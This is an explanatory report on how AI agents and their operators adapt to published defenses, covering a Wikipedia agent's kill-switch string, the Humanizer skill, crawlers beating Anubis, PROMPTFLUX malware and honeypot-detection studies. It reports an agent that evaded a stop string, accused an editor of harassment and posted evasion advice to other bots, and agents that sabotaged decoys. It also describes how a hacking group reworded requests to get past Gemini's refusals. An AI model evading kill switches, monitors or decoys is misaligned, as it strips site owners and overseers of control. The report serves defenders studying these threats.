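# AI agents that adapt to published defenses against them

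## What does it mean for an agent to adapt to a published defense?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can browse, write and act on its own for many steps. People use agents to book flights, repair software and gather information. Some also use them to post spam, copy whole websites or break into computers, so website and network owners have begun to block agents, detect them or lure them into traps. Much of this defensive work is public. Security companies explain their methods on blogs, academics release their code, and volunteers share findings on open forums. Both the agents and the people who run them can read this material.

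A defense is published if anyone can read how it works. Adaptation is a change to an agent, or to the software around it, that makes a defense less effective against that agent. Defenders still have good reasons to publish, since other defenders learn from the same texts.

### Model, scaffold and operator

An agent is built around a model, which takes in text and produces text. The model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The scaffold is everything around the model: the instructions, tools, memory, filters and the loop that runs them. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the simplest version of that loop, in which the agent receives a prompt, calls the model, carries out an action, observes the result and starts again.

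Many engineers say "harness" instead of "scaffold". Some authors use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles beforehand and "harness" for the software that then executes it, but this distinction is hard to maintain in practice because the software keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents as it runs. *SIA* (2026) treats the two words as equivalent. The operator is the person or organization that runs the agent, and is often not the company that trained the model. An operator may rent a model from a large laboratory, take the scaffold from an open-source project and write only the instructions.

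An invented example shows why the split between model and scaffold matters. A gardening forum announces that it has set up a decoy discussion thread and will suspend every account that replies there. An operator whose agent posts advertisements on the forum reads the announcement and adds a sentence to the agent's instruction file telling it to stay out of that thread. On its next run, the agent skips the decoy. The operator has not changed the model, and she may not have needed to program, since developers can store much of a scaffold's policy as readable text, as *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) proposes.

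Putting the same fact into the model's weights would take far longer, because the developer would have to collect new data, then train, test and release a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and estimates that runs longer than roughly nine months don't make economic sense. After training, developers often take weeks or months to announce the model.

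An operator who holds the weights of an open model, however, can adjust them without waiting for a new release, and *SIA* describes a system that updates both its scaffold and its weights. Developers also now train frontier models with particular scaffolds, according to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), so swapping the scaffold can affect how well the model works.

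### Five kinds of defense

The defenses that people use against agents fall into five kinds:

- Requests not to enter: a site's owner lists, in a public file named robots.txt, the parts of the site that automated visitors should leave alone.
- Detection by traits: the site compares each visitor's fingerprint, meaning recognizable features of its connection, browser or behavior, with what it knows of people and of agents.
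- Traps and decoys: the defender sets up pages or whole systems with no real use, known as honeypots, so that whoever touches them gives themselves away.
- Costs on each visit: the visitor's computer must solve a small puzzle before the page loads, which a single reader hardly notices and a mass visitor pays for millions of times.
- Proof of identity: the agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key, and the site checks the signature to learn whose agent it is.

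These five defenses depend on secrecy to very different degrees. A robots.txt file has to be public to have any effect. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues), the standard for the file, states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization" and warns that listing a path there reveals to everyone that it exists. The puzzles also lose little when their design is known, because they take a lot of computation to solve and little to check, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) explains, and knowing the design does not reduce the computation needed to solve them.

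Signatures follow Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that only the key should need to stay secret. Their weakness is that participation is voluntary. IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, the charter for the engineers now standardizing such signatures, places techniques for telling non-participating bots from human visitors outside the project's scope.

Traps depend most on surprise. In *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025), the security company Cloudflare reported that hidden links, a long-familiar kind of honeypot, had become less effective because bots had begun to look for them. Cloudflare responded with a larger decoy, a network of linked pages that an AI model writes in advance.

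An agent can get past a defense without having adapted to it. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, put seven defenses on decoy websites and sent six web agents to them in January and February 2026. The workings of four of the defenses are public, while Google and Cloudflare keep those of the other three private. Claude for Chrome, a browser extension from Anthropic, got past all seven in its default configuration when it ran the Sonnet 4.5 model. That result shows that the defenses were weak against a capable agent, but not that anybody had studied them and changed something in response. Showing adaptation requires evidence of a change, and showing adaptation to a *published* defense also requires some reason to think that the publication led to the change.

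### The adaptation loop

Adaptation to a published defense has four steps. First, someone publishes the defense, usually the defender or a researcher, though an operator who has worked out a private defense can also publish it. Researchers often publish their detection work in full. In *FP-Agent*, for example, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) released all the materials behind a system that recognizes seven browsing agents by how they type, scroll and move the mouse.

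Second, someone reads it. The reader may be the operator, the agent during a task, or a member of a community that maintains shared agent software.

Third, someone changes the scaffold. An operator can do this by hand, as in the gardening example. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports evidence that the operator of an agent on Wikipedia did so in March 2026. An agent can also change the scaffold if its operator allows it to edit its own files. In a community project, a volunteer writes the change once for everybody.

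Attempts to evade detection can also fail. Crawl4AI and BrowserUse, two of the agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested, advertise an ability to get past bot detection, yet their stealth modes made some defenses more likely to catch them. Crawl4AI's stealth mode changed some browser settings but not others, which produced combinations that real people's browsers rarely show. BrowserUse's stealth traffic came from data-center addresses with a bad reputation. Whatever the developers intended, neither change counts as adaptation to the defenses that caught the agents.

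Fourth, the change spreads. An operator copies it to every agent in a fleet, a project ships it in the next release, or an agent passes it on. The Wikipedia agent, according to Malwarebytes, posted about evading kill switches on a social network for bots. Spread is uneven because scaffolds offer different tools, and *SkVM* (2026) points out that these differences affect whether an agent can carry out a shared set of instructions.

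The adaptation lag is the time from the first step to the first working change. Erosion is the loss of effect that follows as the change spreads. Erosion can take much longer than the lag, since one skilled operator may beat a defense within a day while it goes on stopping nearly everyone else for a year. Defenders respond with a new version, and the loop starts over. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect the recognizable signatures of attacking agents to be shorter-lived than those of conventional attacks, partly because models, scaffolds and tools keep changing anyway. Fayolle and colleagues saw several of their tools change noticeably within four months, though they do not trace those changes to any particular defense.

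### How a text reaches an agent

The second step of the loop can happen by four routes, and they differ greatly in speed.

The agent's operator may read about the published defense and edit the agent in response. An operator who follows the field would typically learn of the defense within hours or days, and the edit takes minutes.

The agent may find the text by searching. This can be the fastest route, because an agent that meets an obstacle mid-task can look it up and read the vendor's documentation before trying again. The agent loses what it learned when the task ends, unless its scaffold includes persistent memory, which *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) counts among a harness's normal parts.

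The text may also arrive inside a shared add-on, such as a plug-in or a "skill" (a reusable package of instructions and routines). The add-on's author has already read about the defense, so an operator may install the add-on without ever having heard of the defense it helps the agent avoid. Once the add-on is written, this route is quick and requires the least expertise from operators.

An agent can learn about a published defense through its model's training data, but this route is slow. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5*, that model's training data ended in January 2026, and the model was released on June 9, more than four months later. For its successor, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of September 1. A newer model may not have newer data. Anthropic's current table lists the same June cutoff for Fable 5.2 and three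 other models, so a defense published in July 2026 had not reached any of the four through training. When a new model's training data does include a defense, every agent that runs on that model may carry the knowledge, without any decision by its operator. It is much less certain that the model will recall one web page among billions and connect it with the site in front of it.

### Reading and probing

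Operators and agents can also learn about a defense without reading about it, by probing. They try something, see whether it works, change one thing and try again. Keeping the method private doesn't prevent this, because the defense still has to act on visitors, and each visible action gives them information. Cloudflare gave this as its reason for building the labyrinth, since blocking a bot can alert the attacker, who then changes approach. The company served decoy pages instead of refusing requests, hoping that probers would mistake failure for success and learn nothing. It then explained the idea in a blog post, which revealed part of what the decoys were designed to hide.

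Unlike probing a defense, reading about it leaves no trace on the defender's side. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that a defensive layer is valuable against agents that learn from failure partly because it forces them to make repeated attempts, each of which gives the defender another chance to notice and remove the attacker. Publishing the full code of a defense can remove this advantage, because anyone can then install it on their own machine and probe it unobserved for as long as they like. Fayolle and colleagues did this for research with the puzzle system Anubis and the CAPTCHA system Prosopo.

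Agents also don't always probe well. In the same experiment, prompting the agents to change their behavior when a site blocked them did not raise the overall success rate. This is weak evidence about a determined operator, because such an operator can return for weeks and rewrite the scaffold between visits, and because newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

Security researchers call an attacker adaptive if they know a defense, or learn about it by trying attacks, and adjust to it. A static test runs a defense against a fixed set of attacks. Because it leaves out attackers who read about the defense or probe it, it can make the defense look much more effective than it will be in use.

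### False positives and missed detections

Detection by traits usually produces a score. Cloudflare, for example, combines known fingerprints, browser checks and machine learning to estimate how likely a request is to be automated, according to *Proof-of-Agentness*. The site then blocks visitors whose scores pass a chosen threshold. The defense can make a false positive, where it wrongly blocks or flags a legitimate user or message, or a missed detection, where an agent gets through.

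Suppose a site receives 10,000 visits a day, 9,900 from people and 100 from unwanted agents, and scores each visit from 0 to 100 by how much it looks like an agent's. With a blocking threshold of 90, the site stops 60 agents and 20 people. The owner thinks 40 missed agents is too many and lowers the threshold to 70. The site now stops 30 more agents but also 280 more people, so more than three quarters of the visitors it blocks are human. Raising the threshold again would let in more people, but also more agents. No change to the threshold reduces both errors, because the scores of people and agents overlap.

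Only better evidence can lower both kinds of error. Wang and colleagues found that three of their seven agents produced the same browser fingerprint on a Mac, so a classifier that used only browser features labeled all three as the same agent. That classifier had an F1 score of about 0.8 (F1 counts both kinds of error, and 1 is perfect), while one that used only behavior scored within 0.001 of 1. Those figures come from 56 students and seven agents on a purpose-built site, and the researchers warn that future agents may behave more like people.

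Adaptation hurts the defender by moving the agents' scores toward those of human visitors. If 30 of the 60 agents that the strict threshold used to stop now score like people, the owner can either let them in or lower the threshold and turn away more customers. If the owner lowers the threshold, the number of agents stopped may hold steady for a long time even as the defense becomes less effective, and only the number of people blocked will show the decline.

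## Have deployed agents adapted to defenses they could read about?

Yes, although in the clearest case the agent's operator made the change. In March 2026, an editor silenced an agent on Wikipedia with a publicly documented string of characters. The operator then altered the agent's code, and the string stopped working. There has also been a response to a public guide to recognizing AI-written text, though it is unclear whether the response works. Someone has gotten past another public defense, a puzzle that websites place in front of crawlers (programs that copy web pages in bulk), but nobody has identified who.

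### A stop string on Wikipedia

In mid-February 2026, Wikipedia's volunteer editors began a public discussion of how well the site could protect itself against AI agents. By the time The Wikipedian reported on it, more than 36 people had joined, and they had a current case to discuss, an account named TomWikiAssist. In the first week of March, the account had started editing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting and had created several new ones. On March 6, the volunteers who check new articles flagged its writing as AI-generated. The account replied that it was an agent built on Claude, Anthropic's model, and added a note saying so to its user page.

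On the agent's talk page, where Wikipedia users leave each other messages, one editor then posted a stop string, a sequence of characters that makes Claude halt when it reads them. *The Refusal String Attack*, which the agent published on its own blog on March 9, compares the string to the harmless test file used to check antivirus software and notes that a public blog post explains the string. The agent stopped responding, and another editor blocked the account.

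Within a week the blocking editor returned to the talk page, which blocked users can normally still edit, and asked what the agent had been for. The agent answered at length a day later. An editor posted the string again, and this time the agent kept going. It wrote a complaint accusing the editor of harassment and asked someone uninvolved to consider filing it. An administrator then removed its access to the talk page too. In *The Interrogation*, a blog post of March 12, TomWikiAssist (2026) called the string a known technique that did not affect its responses.

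The editor named in the complaint checked the public history of the agent's code and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. The agent's blog describes twelve hours of debugging, a repair by the operator, and a fix proposed for the code base that other operators also use.

The repair took about three days at most, since the editors flagged the agent on March 6 and the March 9 post describes it as already fixed. It may have been quicker, because tom-assistant writes on the blog's front page, *Tom's Notes*, that every post waits at least a day as a draft.

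The lag was longer if counted from the day the string became public, but that figure would mean little here because the operator and the agent seem to have run into the defense before they read about it. The twelve hours of debugging suggest that neither recognized the string at first. Publication probably helped them afterward, since the documentation explained what the string did. The editor had also written next to the string that it was a test of the Claude kill switch.

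The code history is the best evidence in the case because it doesn't depend on anyone's account of events. It is still secondhand, since The Wikipedian relays what the editor found and got no answer from the person it believed to be the operator. The blog is weaker evidence because its author is a language model describing itself. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) also reports that the operator, Bryan Jacobs, later said he "might have suggested" the agent write about its experience on Wikipedia.

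The sources also conflict on two points. Gizmodo reports that the string did not work, which is true of the second attempt but contradicts both The Wikipedian and the agent's own post about the first. The Wikipedian calls the scaffold OpenClaw, while the blog calls it NanoClaw. The difference affects how far the fix could spread, because the agent offered it to NanoClaw, and a change to one project does not automatically reach users of the other.

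By the agent's account, Jacobs set a general direction for its editing, the agent chose the articles, and he learned of the edits when Wikipedia's editors did. But when the agent broke, he changed the code himself. The blog's index lists an earlier post titled "Writing My Own SOUL.md". Some scaffolds keep standing instructions in a file called SOUL.md, so the agent may have been able to rewrite part of its own scaffold, but nothing indicates that it did so in response to the string.

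According to Gizmodo, the agent posted a warning to other agents on Moltbook, the social network for bots. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) adds that the post described how the agent had found the problem and then suggested ways around it. Neither outlet mentions another agent that changed its behavior as a result.

Wikipedia's editors could reconstruct all this because the agent identified itself as an AI, blogged about its troubles and ran on code with a public history. In *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia*, Barrientos quotes the editor Ilyas Lebleu as saying, "We got pretty lucky with this one operating in the open." Another editor, Benedikt Kristinsson, found the blog useful for working out how to defend against rogue agents.

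On March 19, editors reported a second suspected agent, which was less forthcoming than the first. It routed its traffic through home internet connections and ignored warnings, then went quiet, and the editors blocked it. No blog shows whether its operator changed anything afterward.

### From a guide for editors to an add-on for agents

Wikipedia's volunteers also find AI-written text by reading it closely. In August 2025 a group of them called WikiProject AI Cleanup published a guide, "Signs of AI writing", which describes habits they had noticed across many thousands of examples. According to its introduction, quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025), the list "is not a ban on certain words, phrases, or punctuation". Models learned to write from people, including Wikipedia's contributors, so people sometimes use the same phrases on their own. The guide therefore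 tells editors to look for several signs together, as The Decoder explains in *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors*.

Some readers immediately saw that the list could also help people who write with AI. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia Editors Want to Help You Catch AI Writing*, a news item published when the guide was new, recommended it to anyone who uses AI to write. Briefly's *Want to disguise your AI writing?*, which summarizes a magazine article from the same time, suggests this use in its title.

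About five months later, on January 18, 2026, the developer Siqi Chen published Humanizer, a widely used skill for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that is based on the guide. The skill is a file of instructions the model follows to find certain habits in a text and rewrite them. According to *This plugin uses Wikipedia's AI-spotting guide* (Roth, 2026), Chen says he made it by feeding the editors' list to Claude.

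Chen seems to have done the work quickly. Ecosyste.ms' *humanizer* (2026), an entry in an index of open-source projects, shows that he created the repository at 5:30 a.m. UTC and made his last change of that morning 29 minutes later. He may have prepared the text beforehand, but a job of this kind hardly needs five months, so most of the delay was probably the time before somebody decided to do it.

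Chen then rewrote the add-on from the full text of the Wikipedia article, and an early version covered 24 patterns. By version 2.5.1 it covered 29, and in March it had about 16,800 stars on GitHub, according to Agentpedia's *Humanizer Claude Code skill guide* (2026). Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than use.

Chen's *Humanizer*, a copy of the instructions adapted for another product, lists 34 patterns under the same version number. The growth is consistent with an add-on that is updated as editors extend Wikipedia's guide, but the counts don't show which additions came from the guide and which came from Chen or the people who adapted his file.

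That other product is Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, which includes the add-on by default, so anyone who installs it gets instructions drawn from Wikipedia's guide. Hermes loads them when a user asks it to make a text sound human, and the file also has an instruction to apply them to Hermes's own writing for users. According to the file, Hermes's ordinary style already avoids most of the patterns. Other developers have used the guide too. *de llm* (2026), an add-on from August, combines it with a study of word frequencies in 15.1 million scientific abstracts.

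It is much less certain whether any of this fools anyone. For Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder*, a journalist asked Claude for a passage of about 50 words and ran it through Humanizer. The journalist still found the result unnatural, and GPTZero, a commercial detector, rated it as 100 percent AI-written. This was a very small test, with only one short passage. GPTZero also uses its own method rather than Wikipedia's list, so it could still flag a text after every sign on the list had been removed.

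The guide's actual users are human reviewers at Wikipedia. Testing whether Humanizer makes their work harder would require giving them articles written with and without it, and nobody seems to have published such a test. Until someone does, Humanizer counts only as an attempt at adaptation, because Chen built it from the published defense but the defense may work as well as before. Cleaner prose also doesn't remove invented sources, which Malwarebytes mentions among the problems Wikipedia's editors have found in AI-written articles. A reviewer who looks up the references would still catch those.

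Tech Brew raises another possibility, that chatbots would be recognizable if they all avoided the same words and constructions. Crawl4AI's stealth mode backfired in much the same way.

The guide may also become less reliable for reasons unrelated to evasion. Some people change their style to avoid sounding like a chatbot, while others pick up phrases from the chatbots they use, and either change makes the signs worse at separating human writing from a model's. The signs also produce false positives. In its makers' test on a real paper, the *de llm* add-on found eight instances of one sign, of which only two were worth changing.

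### Crawlers and the Anubis puzzle

The programmer Xe Iaso released the puzzle system Anubis in January 2025 because crawlers were overwhelming a server that held Iaso's code. A visitor's browser solves a puzzle by trying one number after another until a standard calculation gives a result that starts with enough zeros. The server then gives the browser a pass that lets it skip the puzzles for a week.

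In *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, Iaso openly explained how a crawler could get through. Most crawlers at the time could not run JavaScript, the programming language that web pages use, so they could not attempt the puzzle. A crawler that solved it would get in, "because at that point they are functionally a browser." Iaso also said that Anubis would wrongly block some people, such as those using text-only browsers or with JavaScript turned off.

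In mid-August 2025 Codeberg, a Berlin community that hosts open-source code, announced on social media that AI crawlers seemed to have learned to solve Anubis's puzzles. According to Briefly's *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense*, the crawlers slowed the site as if it were under a denial-of-service attack, in which somebody floods a server until it can't respond, and Codeberg traced some of them to networks run by Huawei. On August 28 Andy (2025), in *Anubis for Debian Server?*, shared the news on a Debian mailing list and linked to a press report from August 15.

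Codeberg then found that it had mistakenly been blocking certain ranges of internet addresses only on the parts of its site that Anubis did not cover. On the rest of the site, crawlers from those addresses faced no other block once they solved the puzzle. When Codeberg extended the address block to those pages, the crawling stopped. The report that crawlers had solved the puzzles still stands, but the slowdown had two causes, and an ordinary address block was enough to end it.

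"Learned" can mean two things here. A programmer may have studied Anubis's public code and written a solver for it. Or the crawlers' operators may have switched from simple download programs to full browsers that run without a screen, which solve the puzzle automatically, as any visitor's browser does. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces believed the second had happened. If so, an operator could have defeated Anubis without knowing it existed, since there were other reasons to switch, such as the many sites that need a full browser to display properly.

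Several people had expected this. Jonathan Corbet, who runs the Linux news site LWN, had hesitated to install a system like Anubis because he expected crawler operators to add code to solve the puzzles as soon as the puzzles got in their way. In a conversation started by brennen, in *ai bot traffic*, he explained that these operators use other people's computers and so have little reason to mind the extra processing. Commenters on Hacker News argued that the puzzles take too little computation to deter anyone. Some added that a crawler that keeps its pass can be recognized from one request to the next, so a site can still limit how much that crawler downloads.

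It is also uncertain whether these crawlers were agents. A crawler can be conventional software that gathers text for training a model, with no model making decisions. Codeberg called them AI crawlers, but that describes the presumed purpose of the data, not how the software works. The first success that Codeberg noticed came at most seven months after Iaso's release, but some crawler may have solved the puzzle earlier on a site whose owner did not notice.

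Anubis remained useful after August 2025. In November, Brucker (2025) told other administrators in *More attacks by dump AI-bots* that he was using it "with quite some success". He did not expect this to last, because he thought crawlers would implement the puzzles once enough websites used them. On that view, wider use shortens the time a defense stays effective by making it more worthwhile to defeat.

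By August 2026, the servers that distribute the Linux kernel's source code had reached that stage. Their administrator, Ryabitsev-Prime, reported that bots were solving Anubis puzzles at difficulty 5, the default in Iaso's original release. Anubis and an analysis of suspicious requests together still removed about 45 percent of all requests. The bots that got through looked and acted like real browsers and used roughly a third of the servers' capacity. Ryabitsev-Prime planned to start recognizing visitors by how their software sets up an encrypted connection, and called the effort "a losing game." Nobody knew who was responsible, and one participant in the conversation described AI training as a best guess based on limited information.

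On August 6 Magnus, who looks after the servers of the Haskell programming language project, reported that a crawler had been getting past Anubis through a gap in its list of known bots. He counted 1.4 million different internet addresses behind it in about a day of logs. The crawler ran under its own name, so he could ban it easily once he noticed the name. He said the many crawlers that pose as ordinary browsers are much harder to tell apart from people. The gap looks like an accident, and nothing in his account suggests that the crawler's operators found it by reading Anubis's code.

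The crawlers' gains have also hurt people who had nothing to do with them. In the conversation that brennen started, one administrator wrote that crawlers had hit a public mirror of Linux software so hard that it was now closed to outsiders. A developer on the Haskell list argued that the project should stop running its own code-hosting site because its members were spending their time defending it.

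### Malware that rewrites itself

An agent's software could also change to avoid detection without anyone reading about a defense. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that the group's analysts had identified in early June. The program asks Google's Gemini model for new code that antivirus software will not recognize. One variant requests a rewrite of the entire program every hour.

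PROMPTFLUX changes its code on a schedule. It does not look up how any particular antivirus product works, and Google describes no way for it to learn whether its previous version was caught. Much antivirus software looks for known fragments of code, called signatures, so a program that keeps changing its code may escape detection whether or not its author has read about those defenses.

The feedback came from a person. Google's researchers saw the program's author uploading new versions to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that the likely purpose was to test how well these versions evaded detection. The author was probing, using variations that the program supplied.

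There is also no sign that PROMPTFLUX worked. Its developer had switched off the function that would have installed the rewritten code, and Google found that the program could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. Because PROMPTFLUX depended on Gemini, Google could also act against it directly. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it and used what it had learned to make Gemini refuse such requests.

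Two other cases from Google's investigation come closer to adaptation, and people were behind both. FRUITSHELL, a publicly available program that attackers have used in real operations, contains prewritten text meant to mislead security systems that rely on language models. Its author evidently knew that such systems exist, though Google does not connect the text to any one published defense. In the other case, Gemini refused to help a hacking group with links to China. The group gave a different reason for wanting the help, got an answer, and reused that reason in other requests. Gemini's safeguards are also a defense, and the group learned to get around them by trial and error.

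### Has an agent done it all without a human?

No, none of these cases shows an agent completing the whole adaptation loop on its own. Someone else normally publishes the defense, so the agent's part of the loop would be to read about it, change its scaffold and pass the change on.

TomWikiAssist came closest to adapting to a published defense. By its own account, it wrote up the problem, offered a fix to a shared code base and told other agents. But Jacobs repaired the running agent, and he may have prompted some of the writing. In the Humanizer case, Claude read the guide because Chen gave it the text and asked it to build a tool. The crawlers that solved Anubis puzzles may not have used an AI model, and their operators have not come forward.

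Better evidence would be a log in which an agent encounters a defense, finds a description of it, edits its own instructions or code, and then gets past the same defense, all without being asked to by its operator. Operators hold such logs, and an operator who is evading a block has no reason to publish them, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no agent has done this.

The cases are also aging. PROMPTFLUX used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model that was already old when Google found the malware, and even the Wikipedia agent dates from March 2026. Models have since become much better at long programming tasks. The steps people carried out in these cases were not especially hard: Jacobs fixed a bug in a scaffold, and Chen had a model condense a web page into instructions. An agent with permission to edit its own files could plausibly do either today.

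| Case | Who read about the defense | Who made the change | Time taken | Did it work? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TomWikiAssist, March 2026 | Operator and agent, probably after the string had stopped the agent | Operator | About three days at most from first use | Yes, against the same string | Code history, reported secondhand; the agent's blog |
| Humanizer, January 2026 | Chen, who gave the guide to Claude | Chen, with Claude | Five months from publication | Unknown; one sample failed against a detector | Public repository and product documentation |
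| Anubis, August 2025 | Unknown; perhaps nobody | Unknown crawler operators | At most seven months from release to Codeberg's report | Partly; Anubis still filters some traffic | Statements by site administrators |
| PROMPTFLUX, June 2025 | No sign that anyone did | Gemini, at the program's request, with the author testing versions | Hourly by design in one variant | Not shown | Google's analysis of the code |

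## How much does knowing a defense help an attacking agent?

Knowing how to recognize a defense can help an agent a lot. In a matched experiment from 2026, agents without help identified 19 percent of the decoys they met, while agents whose instructions explained the signs identified 97 percent. A bare warning that decoys may be present can instead hinder an attacker. Such a warning slowed down human attackers, and it seems to slow some AI agents too. The advantage also depends on the model, since a strong model can work out some of what a weaker one has to read.

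Measuring the effect requires a comparison group, because an agent can avoid a trap without knowing anything about it. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, gave a small model access to a test server that contained several decoys and one real leaked key. In both sessions with decoys, the model found the real key, exported the protected records within six requests and never touched a decoy. It avoided the decoys because it had found what it needed first, although this looked like skill at spotting traps. Ghifiardi then replaced the real key with a fake one, which another small model used in 19 of 20 sessions.

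### Agents that differ only in what they know

*Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) makes the comparison missing from Ghifiardi's sessions. Its agent, also called Rouxii, does penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A language model decides which probes to run, and fixed programs run them and return the same output whenever the target is in the same state. The model then labels each service on the network as real, a honeypot or absent.

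Two versions of the agent used the same models, probes, targets and sequence of steps. The uninformed version received the raw output of each probe. The informed version also received notes on which features of that output matched known honeypot fingerprints, and a rule for judging from those matches whether the target was a honeypot.

Both versions attacked eleven network setups. Each setup had a place for SSH, a common remote-login service. That place held a real service, an open-source honeypot called Cowrie, or nothing. Two other places held simulated industrial equipment or nothing. The researchers used three open models of roughly 30 billion parameters each and ran every combination twelve times, so each version made 396 runs and encountered 1,008 decoys. The study's full count of 1,544 reports includes those from two older attack programs that cannot recognize decoys.

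The uninformed agents correctly identified 189 of the 1,008 decoys and the informed agents identified 979, although both groups had nearly the same evidence. Among the services the agents labeled real or honeypot, the probe output contained at least one known fingerprint in 1,232 of 1,237 cases for the uninformed group and 1,247 of 1,252 for the informed group. The uninformed agents usually had a fingerprint in their output but did not treat it as a sign of deception. Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that "framing, not evidence, is the binding constraint on detection."

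The informed agents received more than "framing." Their notes identified the relevant features of the three honeypot products in the test and explained what those features meant. The experiment therefore shows how much an operator can gain by building published fingerprints into a scaffold. An agent that came across a research paper during a task would have to extract and apply the fingerprints itself, and it might do worse. The experiment also didn't test the informed agents on any honeypot missing from their notes.

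The overall figures combine two quite different results, which the counts for each model make visible:

| Model | SSH decoys identified, uninformed | SSH decoys identified, informed | Industrial decoys identified, uninformed | Industrial decoys identified, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 0 of 288 | 288 of 288 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 20 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 33 of 288 | 288 of 288 |
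| DeepSeek-R1 | 30 of 48 | 45 of 48 | 58 of 288 | 262 of 288 |
| All three | 98 of 144 | 141 of 144 | 91 of 864 | 838 of 864 |

Honeypot identification rose from 68 to 98 percent on SSH and from 11 to 97 percent on simulated industrial equipment. The industrial figure is harder to interpret because the test contained no real industrial devices. An agent that called every industrial device a honeypot would have been right about all 864 of them, out of 1,008 decoys in total.

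The notes made the agents more accurate on SSH rather than just more suspicious. The informed agents wrongly called the real SSH service a honeypot in 1 of 142 cases (0.7 percent), compared with 7 of 142 for the uninformed agents. Nobody knows yet whether the same would hold for industrial equipment, and Cordeiro and colleagues make no claim about it.

The informed agents were also more likely to sabotage the decoys they had found. The researchers had prepared programs that could disable some of the decoys or falsify the information they collect, and each agent could decide whether to use them. The informed agents chose to use them in 655 of 663 cases and the uninformed agents in 140 of 195. With these ready-made tools, the agents often stayed to sabotage a honeypot they had recognized, whereas defenders normally expect an attacker to leave.

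### Acting on a suspicion

Outside an experiment, an agent can rarely be sure whether a machine is a honeypot. It has some degree of suspicion, a limited budget and other machines it could attack instead. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for choosing targets under these conditions.

Their agent first compares each machine's responses with those of known honeypots and known real systems. The comparison produces a score *b* between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the machine looks more genuine. The agent drops machines that score below 0.5. It then estimates how attractive each remaining machine is:

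*r* = *bV* − (1 − *b*)*P*

*V* is the severity of the machine's known vulnerability, from 0 to 1. *P* is a penalty for entering a honeypot. The researchers set it at 0.438, based on the losses of a simpler stopping rule.

Suppose one machine has a very serious vulnerability (*V* = 0.9) but looks only slightly more genuine than fake (*b* = 0.55). Its value is 0.495 − 0.197, or about 0.30. Another machine has a milder vulnerability (*V* = 0.6) but looks much more genuine (*b* = 0.8). Its value is 0.480 − 0.088, or about 0.39, so the agent attacks it first.

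The rule also accounts for money already spent by subtracting *μc* from *r*, where *c* is what the agent has spent so far on running the model against that machine and *μ* measures the pressure on the budget. After each round, *μ* rises if the agent spent faster than planned and falls if it spent more slowly. The agent therefore abandons an expensive target sooner when the budget is running down. If it gets into a machine, it runs another check and leaves if the machine no longer looks genuine.

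Xie and colleagues tested the rule on 8 honeypots and 12 real machines with known vulnerabilities, and report that it helped agents allocate their budget effectively. Two features of the test made the attacker's job easier. The detector's training examples could come from the same honeypot families as its test cases, and the researchers had configured the honeypots and real machines to differ on a trait that the second check measures. A defender who removed that difference would make the check less useful.

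Under this rule, a detector can help an attacker without being close to perfect, because even an uncertain score shifts effort toward better targets. The rule can also protect a real server that looks like a honeypot, because the server gets a low *b* and the agent leaves it until later or skips it.

### A warning without details

An attacker who learns only that a network may contain decoys has reason to doubt everything on it. The Tularosa study tested this on 130 professional red-teamers, people who attack systems to test them. It varied separately whether the network contained decoys and whether participants were told that it might. According to a summary by Cordeiro and colleagues, warned participants made less progress and put in more effort, even when they could not reliably tell which machines were decoys.

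AI agents may react similarly. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, ran a version of the study with ten AI models in a test environment on Amazon's cloud service. The decoys were canaries, planted items such as fake credentials that alert the defender when anyone uses them. *Webinar* (Brucato, 2026) reports 951 attack runs in total and says that warning a model about possible deception can "dramatically cut full compromise." *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026), a commentary on a different study, lists Claude Opus 4.7 among the affected models and says its success rate fell considerably.

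Tracebit has a commercial interest in the finding, and the size of the effect matters to anyone relying on it. Still, the finding fits the results from people and Xie and colleagues' rule. A warning raises the expected risk of attacking every target but gives the attacker no new way to tell them apart.

Rouxii contains a smaller test of the same question. Each agent chose its next step twice, once with no warning and once after being told that honeypots were present. After the warning, the uninformed agents decided to avoid 23 percent of the targets they had planned to attack, and the informed agents decided to avoid 40 percent. These targets included real services as well as decoys, so the informed agents' extra caution may have led them to pass up some real services.

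False information can help the defender even more. Tracebit planted a fake security report in its test environment that described real targets as canaries (*Making attacking agents pay*, 2026). Four models reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report, but in only 2 of 40 with it. Some agents believed the report and stopped early, leaving exploitable targets untouched.

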